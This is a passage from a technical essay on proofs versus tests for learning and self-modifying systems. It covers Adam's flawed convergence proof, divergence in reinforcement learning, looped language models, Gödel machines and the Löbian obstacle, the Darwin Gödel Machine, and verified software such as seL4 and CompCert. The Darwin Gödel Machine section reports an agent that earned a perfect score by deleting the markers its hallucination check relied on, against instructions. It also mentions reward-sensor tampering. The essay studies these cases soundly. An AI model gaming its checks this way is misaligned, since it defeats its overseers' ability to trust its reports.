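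Kingma and Ba claimed to prove that Adam's average regret goes to zero. Regret is the total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameter value. Reddi, Kale and Kumar found a mistake in the proof (*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, 2019). The proof assumes that the effective step size, α/√v, never increases. But v can fall as Adam gives old slopes less weight, which makes the effective step size grow.

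They also showed that the theorem itself is false. In one of their counterexamples, the parameter x has to stay between −1 and 1, and the loss has slope C at every third step and slope −1 at the other two, with C greater than 2. Over three steps, the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1. Let C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. Once v has settled into a repeating pattern, it works as follows:

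| Step | Slope | v | Movement, in units of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

The steep slope immediately increases v, so Adam takes only a slightly larger step in the right direction than in the wrong one. It moves the parameter by +0.68 every three steps, so the parameter ends up at x = 1, the worst point available. Plain gradient descent would move it by −1 every three steps and end up at the best point.

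Nobody would choose β₂ = 0.1 in practice, but Reddi and colleagues found a counterexample for every pair of settings with β₁ < √β₂. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) write in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that these pairs include the published settings for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are all β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. They extend the result to every fixed pair of settings and to newer methods such as AdamW and Muon. Their counterexample has the same three-step pattern, with C = 2 + δ for some small δ.

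Adam trains large models well despite these results, which are partly about very small losses. The average regret in Heilman and Mohanty's example is 2δ/3. By their formulas, Adam with GPT-3's values of β₁ and β₂ moves in the wrong direction only if δ is below about 0.003, so the average regret is below 0.002. Adam still ends up at the worst point in this example, but that point is barely worse than the best. Adam may do worse on other sequences of losses, especially if steep slopes are rare but informative. Reddi and colleagues report that practitioners had already seen Adam fail in such cases.

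What can be proved about Adam's convergence also depends on whether its settings or the problem is chosen first. The counterexamples are problems constructed to make Adam fail after its settings have been fixed. In practice, a developer starts with a particular problem and looks for settings that work. Heilman and Mohanty describe later theorems showing that, once the problem is fixed, some settings make Adam converge. Another theorem in their survey shows that, on a class of random problems with bowl-shaped losses, Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data have a symmetric distribution. These theorems are compatible with the counterexamples because they have different premises.

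Reddi and colleagues proposed a modified method, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far to prevent the effective step size from growing. But Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that AMSGrad's convergence proof was also flawed, because it treated settings that can differ as equal, and they gave a new proof. AMSGrad now has better guarantees than Adam, yet Heilman and Mohanty think Adam is still more widely used.

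The original theorem about Adam was false, and the error remained in a widely read paper for several years. Checking the proof by machine would have exposed it. But correcting the theorem changed practice very little, which suggests that developers had been relying on Adam's track record rather than the proof.

Some theorems about Adam are irrelevant to most users. For example, *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that Adam and related methods fail to reach the lowest possible training loss for a broad class of networks, but a network can be very useful without reaching it.

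### Learning values from somebody else's experience

Value iteration converges when the agent keeps a separate table entry for every observation. For large problems, the agent instead has to estimate values with a function, such as a neural network. Because the same parameters affect many situations, changing the estimate for one also changes the estimates for others.

Function approximation can make an agent's estimates grow without limit when it is combined with bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Bootstrapping means updating one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from the experience of another, for example from old recordings. Researchers call the combination of all three the deadly triad.

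van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain this with a two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. All rewards are zero, so the correct values are zero. The agent estimates the value of the first state as w and that of the second, which follows it, as 2w. If the agent updates only the first state, its target is γ × 2w, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the update is

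w → w + 0.1 × (2γw − w)

At γ = 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08. The agent raises w to bring the first estimate closer to its target, but this raises the target by more than it raises the estimate. After 100 updates, w has grown about 2,200-fold.

Learning from the agent's own experience solves the problem in this example. Suppose the agent spends ten steps in the second state before the episode ends and updates that state's value at each step. The first nine updates each multiply w by 0.96, and the last, at the end of the episode, multiplies it by 0.6. Together with the factor of 1.08 from the first state, these updates reduce w to about 45% of its starting value.

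Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample works the same way but has more states. Several outer states lead to a central one, and the value estimates for all of them share a parameter that counts twice as much for the central state. If the agent updates every state equally often, updates to the outer states can raise the shared parameter faster than updates to the central state lower it. The estimates then diverge, even though some setting of the parameters would give the correct values exactly.

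Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved in 1997 that learning converges with probability 1, under standard conditions on the step sizes, if the estimates are a linear function of the parameters and the agent learns the values of a fixed policy by following that policy. The proof shows that the update is a contraction when distances are weighted by how often the agent visits each state. The estimates may still be inaccurate. For the simplest version of the method, the proven upper bound on the error is 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best linear estimate, or 100 times at γ = 0.99.

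These premises exclude many practical systems. DeepMind's DQN, introduced in 2013, learned to play many Atari games using a neural network, off-policy learning and bootstrapping. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), most researchers had focused for some time on linear functions because they have better convergence guarantees. After DQN's success, other researchers began to study experimentally when learning with neural networks is stable.

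Van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 versions of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 100. They called any larger estimate "soft divergence". No run's estimates grew without limit, at least over its roughly 20 million frames. But soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs with ordinary Q-learning, the basic off-policy method. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100.

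The theory of the deadly triad was quite good at predicting what makes this worse:

- With less bootstrapping, ordinary Q-learning became more stable. The share of runs with soft divergence was 94% when the targets used one step of real rewards and 21% when they used ten.
- When the training data differed more from the agent's own experience, the share rose from 52% to 77%.
- Double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation and takes its targets from an older copy of the network, had a rate of only about 10%.

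The researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but for ordinary Q-learning the rate of divergence rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones. The larger networks still played better, although runs with unrealistic estimates generally played badly. An agent can therefore avoid unlimited divergence and still learn poorly.

The theorems in this case are all true. DQN doesn't satisfy the premises of the convergence theorem, so its success doesn't contradict the theorem, and its failure wouldn't have either. The counterexamples show that divergence can happen, but a developer also needs to know how often it happens, which only measurements have shown.

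*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the divergence to the lack of a fixed objective, which bootstrapping methods generally don't minimize because their targets change with the estimates. This also makes stability harder to prove, because there is no obvious counterpart to Hopfield's energy that every update must reduce. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) studied when an approximate version of the deep Q-learning update is a contraction. They used the answer to design an algorithm that learned stably on simulated robot tasks without the usual tricks, such as taking targets from an older copy of the network. An approximate theory can therefore be useful for design even if it doesn't prove that the finished system will converge.

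### Looped language models

More recently, designers have tried to build systems that satisfy the premises of stability theorems by construction. A looped language model passes its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can use more computation on a problem without more parameters. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes how the states of such models approach fixed points as the number of loops grows. Further loops then barely change the state, so the model can skip some of the computation.

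A loop that is a contraction, like the halving rule, converges to the same state from every start. A model that received a question only as its starting state would therefore give every question the same answer. If the question q enters at every step, as in x → 0.5x + q, the fixed point is 2q, which depends on the question.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves a more general version of this. Looped networks that don't receive the input again at each step can't have fixed points that depend strongly on it. Feeding the input in again and suitably normalizing (rescaling) the state reliably allows fixed points that attract nearby states and vary smoothly with the input. Labovich trained small models on chess, sudoku and running sums, and their performance matched the predictions. These theorems don't guarantee correct answers, but they are more relevant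 to performance than Hopfield's because they cover whether the final state depends on the input as well as whether the system settles.

Stable loops don't guarantee stable training either, because training changes the parameters and thus the update rule. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) reports that normalizing the output of each layer keeps the state from growing without limit but can make a deep network hard to train. The paper proposes changes meant to keep the state bounded while making the network easier to train, and its model stops looping when it reaches a fixed point. With 7 million parameters, the model outperformed others of its size on difficult sudokus and mazes.

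Larger models have had similar problems. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the developers of the looped language model Ouro saw sudden jumps in the loss with eight loops and reduced the number to four. *Parcae* (2026) presents a model whose loop is a contraction by design, but its developers also changed how they sampled the number of loops during training and found that this reduced the jumps in the loss.

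Parcae outperformed ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters and the same training data. That comparison favours looped models because each loop takes extra computation. *Closing the Loop* reports that recent studies mostly find that looped models perform worse than ordinary ones given the same amount of computation. The stability theorems can help a developer get a looped model to train, but they don't show whether it uses computation better than an ordinary one.

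## Should a self-modifying system demand a proof or a test before it changes itself?

A looped language model keeps the same update rule after training, so a theorem about that rule continues to apply. A self-modifying system can replace its rule, so its designers have to decide what evidence it needs before a change takes effect. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, needs a proof, while the Darwin Gödel Machine from 2025 needs only benchmark results.

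### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs that some rewrite of the machine's code would be useful. A rewrite may replace either program. The machine works as follows:

1. The designers supply axioms about how the hardware executes instructions, what the initial code is, how the environment may respond, and which inputs count as reward. The axioms also define a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.
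2. The proof searcher runs many small programs that construct proofs. They can only add axioms, rules' consequences and direct readings of the machine's own memory, so they can't insert an invalid step. They also write a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would carry out a rewrite.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of a proof is a "target theorem", which has the form u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t), where u is the utility function.
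4. If it is, and time t has not yet passed, the machine runs *switchprog* at time t.

The right-hand side of the target theorem includes everything the machine might do if it doesn't switch, such as finding a better rewrite later. Suppose a machine has a million steps left to live and earns 1 per step. Installing a rewrite would take 1,000 steps without reward, after which the machine would earn 1.2 per step, for a total of 1,198,800, compared with 1,000,000 if it never changed. But if the searcher would find a 10-step way to install the same improvement after another 50 steps, waiting would earn 1,199,978. The target theorem is then false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it and will wait.

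Under Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, running an accepted *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative, provided the axioms are consistent. This follows almost directly from the form of the target theorem. The new program need not be the best possible one, and the optimality is relative to the axioms and the utility function. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that the conclusion holds for a real machine, because consistent axioms can still describe the wrong hardware or environment.

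A Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one. This gives it a reason to keep its goals, much as GOLEM's goal evaluator does, but it doesn't make the goals good. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best policy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever, and where the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A Gödel machine controlling the cleaning robot, whose reward axioms refer to the sensor, could prove that it should cover the sensor.

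### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some target theorems have short proofs. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine starts with a time-limited version of AIXI, which needs an enormous setup phase before it acts. If the axioms imply that pressing a lever brings the maximum reward, the machine can easily prove that it should stop the setup and press the lever.

The changes developers want to make to current AI agents are rarely this simple. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent built on a language model. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on how the model was trained. A proof that it helps would have to derive, from axioms, how a network with billions of parameters will respond to the tool on tasks that nobody has described formally. Zhang and colleagues conclude that proving most changes beneficial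 is impossible in practice.

Even when a proof exists, finding it can take too long. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-constructing programs according to their prior probability P. He shows that it finds a proof within a constant factor of the time the right program needs, but this factor is on the order of 1/P. With 16 equally likely instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a P of 16⁻²⁰, so the factor is about 10²⁴. If the program needs 1,000 steps and the computer does a billion steps per second, the bound on the search time is nearly 40 billion years. The machine could later install a faster searcher, but the slow one would first have to find the proof for that change.

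Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is useful, so it has to ignore improvements that have no such proof. Some will have none, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that the machine's proof system, if consistent, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much with unprovable improvements either. But people adopt many improvements without proof, after trying them out.

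The case for proof is stronger where testing is impossible. If the system's goal is reward over its whole lifetime, fully testing one policy takes that whole lifetime and leaves no time to use the result. Checking a proof about the policy usually takes far less time.

### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that demands proofs also has to evaluate successors that will act on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The paper calls this tiling, after a pattern that repeats across a floor. The most straightforward way to formalize tiling runs into what the paper calls the Löbian obstacle.

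Let T be a formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form "if T proves φ, then φ is true":

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If we add "not φ" to T as an axiom, the enlarged system proves "T does not prove φ".
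2. If T does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" to T can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged system can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent. But if "not φ" contradicts T, then T proves φ.

Suppose an agent builds a successor only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor also uses T and takes an action only after proving that it is safe. The parent can work out that the successor will open a valve only if T proves that opening it is safe. To conclude that opening the valve is safe, the parent must also prove in T that if T proves this, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves that only if T already proves that opening the valve is safe. The parent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action the successor might take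 is safe, but successors are often built to deal with situations that the parent can't foresee.

A general rule that everything T proves is true wouldn't help. The rule would cover the statement 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem T would prove 0 = 1.

An agent that demands a proof before it changes itself will reject some safe rewrites because they have no proof. More seriously, it can't even approve an exact copy of itself. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove this problem, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

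This matters for the Gödel machine because a target theorem covers all later rewrites by the new program. If the new program also relies on proofs, the machine can't justify those rewrites by assuming that whatever its own proof system proves is true. It would need a more specific argument, such as that the new program makes the same decisions as the old one but faster.

### Ways around the obstacle and their costs

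One solution is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄. But after five generations the successor uses T₀ and can't approve another one in this way. The designers could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, so the limit on generations isn't necessarily a practical problem. The greater problem is that no agent can trust a successor whose proof system is as strong as its own, even though the purpose of self-improvement is to build better successors.

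Another solution is for the parent to prove only that its successor will never act without a proof of safety in T, rather than that the successor's actions will be safe. A fixed proof checker could enforce this. However, the designers then have to justify T themselves, no later version can adopt a better proof system, and the agent no longer has its own proof that the outcome will be safe.

A third option is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on an observation by Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents maximize expected utility under updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning about its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy for all situations at once. Demski and colleagues show that it never strictly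 prefers to modify itself:

1. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy makes the same outward choices without modifying anything.
2. They assume that utility depends only on outward choices, so both policies are equally good.

The assumption excludes rewrites that save time or energy without changing any decisions, though such savings are among the best reasons for self-modification. The theorem also doesn't rule out self-modification when the agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not doing so. And a powerful agent can't realistically work out a complete policy in advance. If it could, it wouldn't have to trust later decisions that it couldn't predict.

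An agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter offers it a red and a green button twice and erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a 30% probability to its other choice being green, the expected value of green is $3 and that of red is $3.50. It therefore chooses red, although it would get more by choosing green both times. Such an agent might benefit from modifying itself. To prove that an agent has no incentive to do so, Demski and colleagues first assume that these coordination failures don't occur, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then look for weaker assumptions. They present all their results as mathematical sketches.

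### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system that tests its successors doesn't need to prove anything about their reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. The Darwin Gödel Machine by Zhang and colleagues uses such tests to improve coding agents. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and a body of code that gives the model its tools and organizes its work. The agents can rewrite this code but not the model. An archive initially contains a single simple agent, and the system repeats the following loop:

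1. It selects a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be selected, and agents that already have many children are less likely.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks. On the SWE-bench benchmark, it begins with 10 tasks and adds 50 more if the agent passes this stage. The most promising agents get 200 tasks in total.
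4. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks the system had used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best.

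Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench. A version in which the first agent made all the changes, so that no agent improved its own ability to make further changes, still gained 19. Self-modification therefore accounts for at most 11 of the 30 points. The archive matters more, because the version that kept only the latest working agent gained 3 points. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that rejected every drop in the score would have excluded them. A Gödel machine could accept a change that lowered its score, but only after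 proving that the change would lead to better results later.

The improvements partly carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the model in the best Polyglot agent, it beat the first agent by only a little over one percentage point.

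On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. This wasn't a serious problem in the experiments because the agents ran in isolated environments and the earlier versions remained available. A system that tested changes on its only running copy would have a roughly even chance of losing its ability to edit code with each change.

### When a change defeats the test

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at modifying code, which is plausible because self-modification here is itself a coding task. In another experiment, they tried to fix a problem with the language model, which sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool and made up the result. They ran the system for 150 rounds to find agents that did this less often, but a better score did not mean that an agent had achieved this goal.

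To detect false reports of tool use, the code added special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On a scale from 0 to 2, one agent scored 1.67, partly by removing made-up results from the output. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes by deleting the code that added the markers. The check could then no longer detect false reports, though the model could still produce them.

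The agent did this despite instructions not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that agents cheated more often when the functions were visible. But the markers the check relied on were in code the agents could edit. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes putting the evaluator, its hidden tasks and the audit log outside the agent's control. A change would have to improve performance on held-out tasks by a set amount and meet a safety threshold. This would help if the protected part included everything the check relied on, but the paper reports no implementation.

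In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive stay fixed. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes two later systems that change how selection works. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates the long-term promise of an agent's whole line of descendants, which makes sense if a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in limited periods to keep the target reasonably stable. The risk is that a later agent scores higher because the evaluator has become easier to satisfy.

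### An error budget for repeated tests

Even an evaluator that no agent can manipulate will sometimes accept a useless change by luck. Suppose each useless change has a 5% chance of passing. If a system tries 100 of them and the results are independent, it will accept five on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

An error budget limits the total chance of a false acceptance. To keep it at or below 5% over 100 tries, the designers can allow each try a 0.05% chance. This works even if the results aren't independent, because the chance of at least one false acceptance is never more than the sum of the individual chances. If nobody knows how many tries there will be, the designers can allow the nth try a chance of 5% divided by n(n + 1). The allowances are then 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and they add up to no more than 5% however long the system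 runs.

Stricter tests need more runs. Suppose the current agent is known to solve 50% of a large population of tasks, and the designers want an 80% chance of accepting a new agent that solves 55%. A standard approximation gives these numbers of test tasks per try:

| Chance of accepting a useless change | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 620 |
| 0.05% (100 equal shares) | 1,700 |
| 0.0005% (100th try of an unlimited series) | 2,760 |

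Cutting the error rate a hundredfold thus takes less than three times as many tasks. Over 100 tries, the number of test runs rises from about 62,000 to 170,000. If the designers kept using 620 tasks with the stricter threshold, the chance of accepting the better agent would fall from 80% to about 21%, so the system would reject most such improvements along with nearly all useless changes.

The calculation is also valid only if earlier results on the test tasks didn't influence the change being tested. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine read the logs of their results before proposing the next feature, so a feature might help only on those tasks. Using new tasks for every try would solve this, but SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, has only 500.

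The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't use an error budget, and it keeps agents that work whether or not they are improvements. Luck matters mostly when someone picks the best agent at the end. If 40 agents each had a true success rate of 20% and took a test of 60 tasks, the best of them would score about 31% on average. A score of 50% is therefore too high to explain by luck alone. On Polyglot, the score fell from 38.0% on the selection tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, as one would expect if luck had raised the first score, but 50 tasks are too few to be sure.

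Proofs don't need an error budget if the axioms are true, because a hundred valid proofs are then as reliable as one. But a single false axiom can invalidate them all. An error budget wouldn't have caught the agent that deleted the markers, because its perfect score wasn't due to luck and more runs would have given the same score.

### Judging changes by experience

Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had worked on systems that judge changes by their effects. His "success-story algorithm" lets a learner modify itself, occasionally checks its rate of reward, and undoes modifications that haven't led to a lasting increase. If a robot received a reward of 1 per step before a change and 0.9 per step ever since, the algorithm would reverse the change. Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measured success doesn't necessarily favour the changes that are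 provably best.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), which Jürgen Schmidhuber co-wrote ten years after the first version of his Gödel machine paper, argues for relying on experience. It presents an architecture called AERA, which starts from a small "seed" of code written by people, builds models of itself and its environment, and continually adds and removes components according to how well they perform. A prototype learned to take part in spoken and visual dialogue with people by observing them.

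Nivel and colleagues argue that a system in a complex, changing world never has enough knowledge or computing time. Its designers can't fully describe the environment in advance, so a Gödel machine would lack the axioms it needs. They therefore expect only a "best effort" from the system, not optimal behaviour. This seems right for most practical tasks, where a system that waited for proofs would hardly ever improve.

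Judging a change by its effects assumes that the system can recognize a bad change and survive it. Reward may rise for other reasons, such as an easier environment, so the system may keep a useless change. Reversing a change to the code also doesn't reverse what the system did in the meantime. In the AIXI example, an agent that has gone through the wrong door can't recover by undoing the change.

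Nivel and colleagues also limit which changes experience can justify. The system can't rewrite the part that manages its motivations, whatever improvement in performance is observed, because the change might allow it to violate its designers' constraints. Whether this is safe depends on whether the system can get around the restriction, and Goertzel expects that systems at or above the human level could.

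### Limits on any general method

Two theory papers from 2026 examine what a self-improving system can establish about its changes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang construct a program that can simulate and modify a full description of itself. They argue that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. They also argue that their construction is equivalent, in a specific sense, to the Gödel machine and therefore inherits its optimality guarantee.

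The undecidability result rules out a method that works for every change, but a particular change can still have a simple proof. Schmidhuber considered a similar objection based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. He replied that the theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its life.

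The other paper, Lu's *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), is about when passing tests can amount to a proof. It considers an agent that learns a yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher about examples, and has to decide when it no longer needs the teacher. In one example, the rule selects some of a number's last three binary digits and answers "yes" if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. The correct rule uses the last two digits. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and gets the answers no, yes and yes.

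A rule that uses only the third digit from the right gives the same three answers but disagrees about the number 1. The third question was wasted because the first two answers already determined its answer. If the agent had asked about 1 instead, only the correct rule would have remained, and three tests would have been enough to guarantee the right answer for every whole number.

This guarantee relies on knowing in advance which rules are possible. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract the information needed for such a guarantee from arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates. If the two programs always give the same answers, a search for a difference never ends. People can still work out the information by hand for many specific families of rules.

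Lu also compared statistical and exact criteria for dismissing the teacher, in simulations where 99% of the examples came from a restricted set and 1% from the full range. The statistical rule had a target error rate of at most 2% and allowed a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the target had been met. It dismissed the teacher in 90.67% of the runs, and the average error rate in those runs was 0.335%. Given the same kind of random examples, the exact rule dismissed the teacher in only 4.83% of the runs, because in the others the necessary rare examples had not come up. When the agent could choose its questions and knew which ones were sufficient, it reached exact certainty within 16 questions in every run.

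## How far does machine-checked verification reach?

A Gödel machine could change its code only after proving something about it. People have written machine-checked proofs about useful programs thousands of lines long, so there is evidence of how much effort such proofs take and how well the verified programs work. People can prove only much narrower properties of neural networks.

### The seL4 kernel

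The seL4 kernel is one of the best-known verified programs. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. seL4 is small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Its developers proved that the C code refines an abstract specification, meaning the code can do only what the specification allows. For example, a specification might let the kernel run any waiting program next, while the code determines which one.

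The developers proved this in two steps, with a more detailed specification in between. If the compiler, the hardware and the unverified code work correctly, the result implies that the kernel never crashes and never gets stuck in an infinite loop while handling a request. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original proof covered 7,500 lines of C, but not the assembly code or the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The group later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so the proof no longer assumes that the compiler works correctly.

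Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and 9 went into general tools and libraries. It is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. At 11 person-years per 7,500 lines, verifying a million-line program would take nearly 1,500 person-years, and the true figure could be higher because a larger program has more parts that can affect one another. In the first step of the proof, about 80% of the work went into invariants, which are statements that stay true whatever the kernel does. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. There are more than 150 invariants, and many depend on others.

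The work also improved the kernel. Before the developers began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects. Verification uncovered another 144. The earlier step of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them because of bugs in the design.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that they kept the seL4 proof up to date for almost a decade while the kernel's requirements, design and code changed. This shows that verified software can evolve, though in this case people maintained the proof.

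### The CompCert compiler

CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C code into processor instructions. By 2011, its proof, written in Coq, had taken 50,000 lines and four person-years (Leroy, 2011, *Verifying a compiler*). The main theorem is that if a C program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert produces a translation, the translation behaves as the C program should.

Both conditions matter. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and the theorem doesn't cover programs that perform them. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, since it would never produce a wrong translation. Regehr's comment on *Trust, But Verify* describes failures compatible with the proof, in which tests of later versions of CompCert found missing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error.

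CompCert also produces code that runs fast enough to be useful. In an early comparison on a small set of programs, its compiled code ran about 12% slower than code from GCC, a widely used compiler, at GCC's second optimization level.

One of CompCert's methods is important for AI. To produce fast code, a compiler has to decide which values to keep in the processor's few registers. The best methods for this are hard to prove correct, so CompCert uses an unverified program to assign values to registers and a small verified program to check that no two values needed at the same time share one. If the check fails, CompCert stops, so users don't have to trust the unverified program.

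### What testing found in verified software

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool Regehr helped to develop that writes random C programs to test compilers. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and compares their outputs. If one compiler's output differs from the others, that compiler probably has a bug. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

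CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, had six bugs in the part that reads C code, which the proof didn't cover at the time. One made the compiler treat −1 as larger than 1. Two other bugs occurred because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out the limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction. CompCert produced numbers that were too large, and the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them.

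Csmith found most of GCC's bugs in the optimizing stages between reading C code and producing processor instructions, but it found none in those stages of CompCert. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. That version could still have had errors that Csmith doesn't look for, such as errors in floating-point arithmetic, which Csmith's random programs didn't use.

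Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, obtained a similar result for IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
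| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could approve incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once |

They looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, although mature unverified systems often have such bugs. Chapar's protocol, for example, was correct on a network that delivers each message once. But the connecting code sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one.

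In both studies, the proofs seem to have prevented the kinds of errors they were meant to prevent. Most of the remaining errors were where the verified part met something else, a more specific form of Fetzer's gap between a proof and a physical machine. People can also test these interfaces. Most of those that Fonseca and colleagues examined had only a few hundred lines of code, and their testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An AGI with a verified core might have a much larger interface, including its sensors, its tools and the people it talks to.

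### Bounding a neural network

Nobody writes a neural network's parameters with a proof in mind, so verifiers usually check a simpler property, which is whether every input in a certain region produces an output that meets a certain condition. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of a given photograph by at most ε, and the condition might be that the network's answer stays the same.

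The region contains too many images to try, so a verifier computes with ranges. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and computes bounds on the result of each operation. These bounds always contain the true result but may be loose. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, although the answer is always 0, because it treats the two copies of x as if they could differ.

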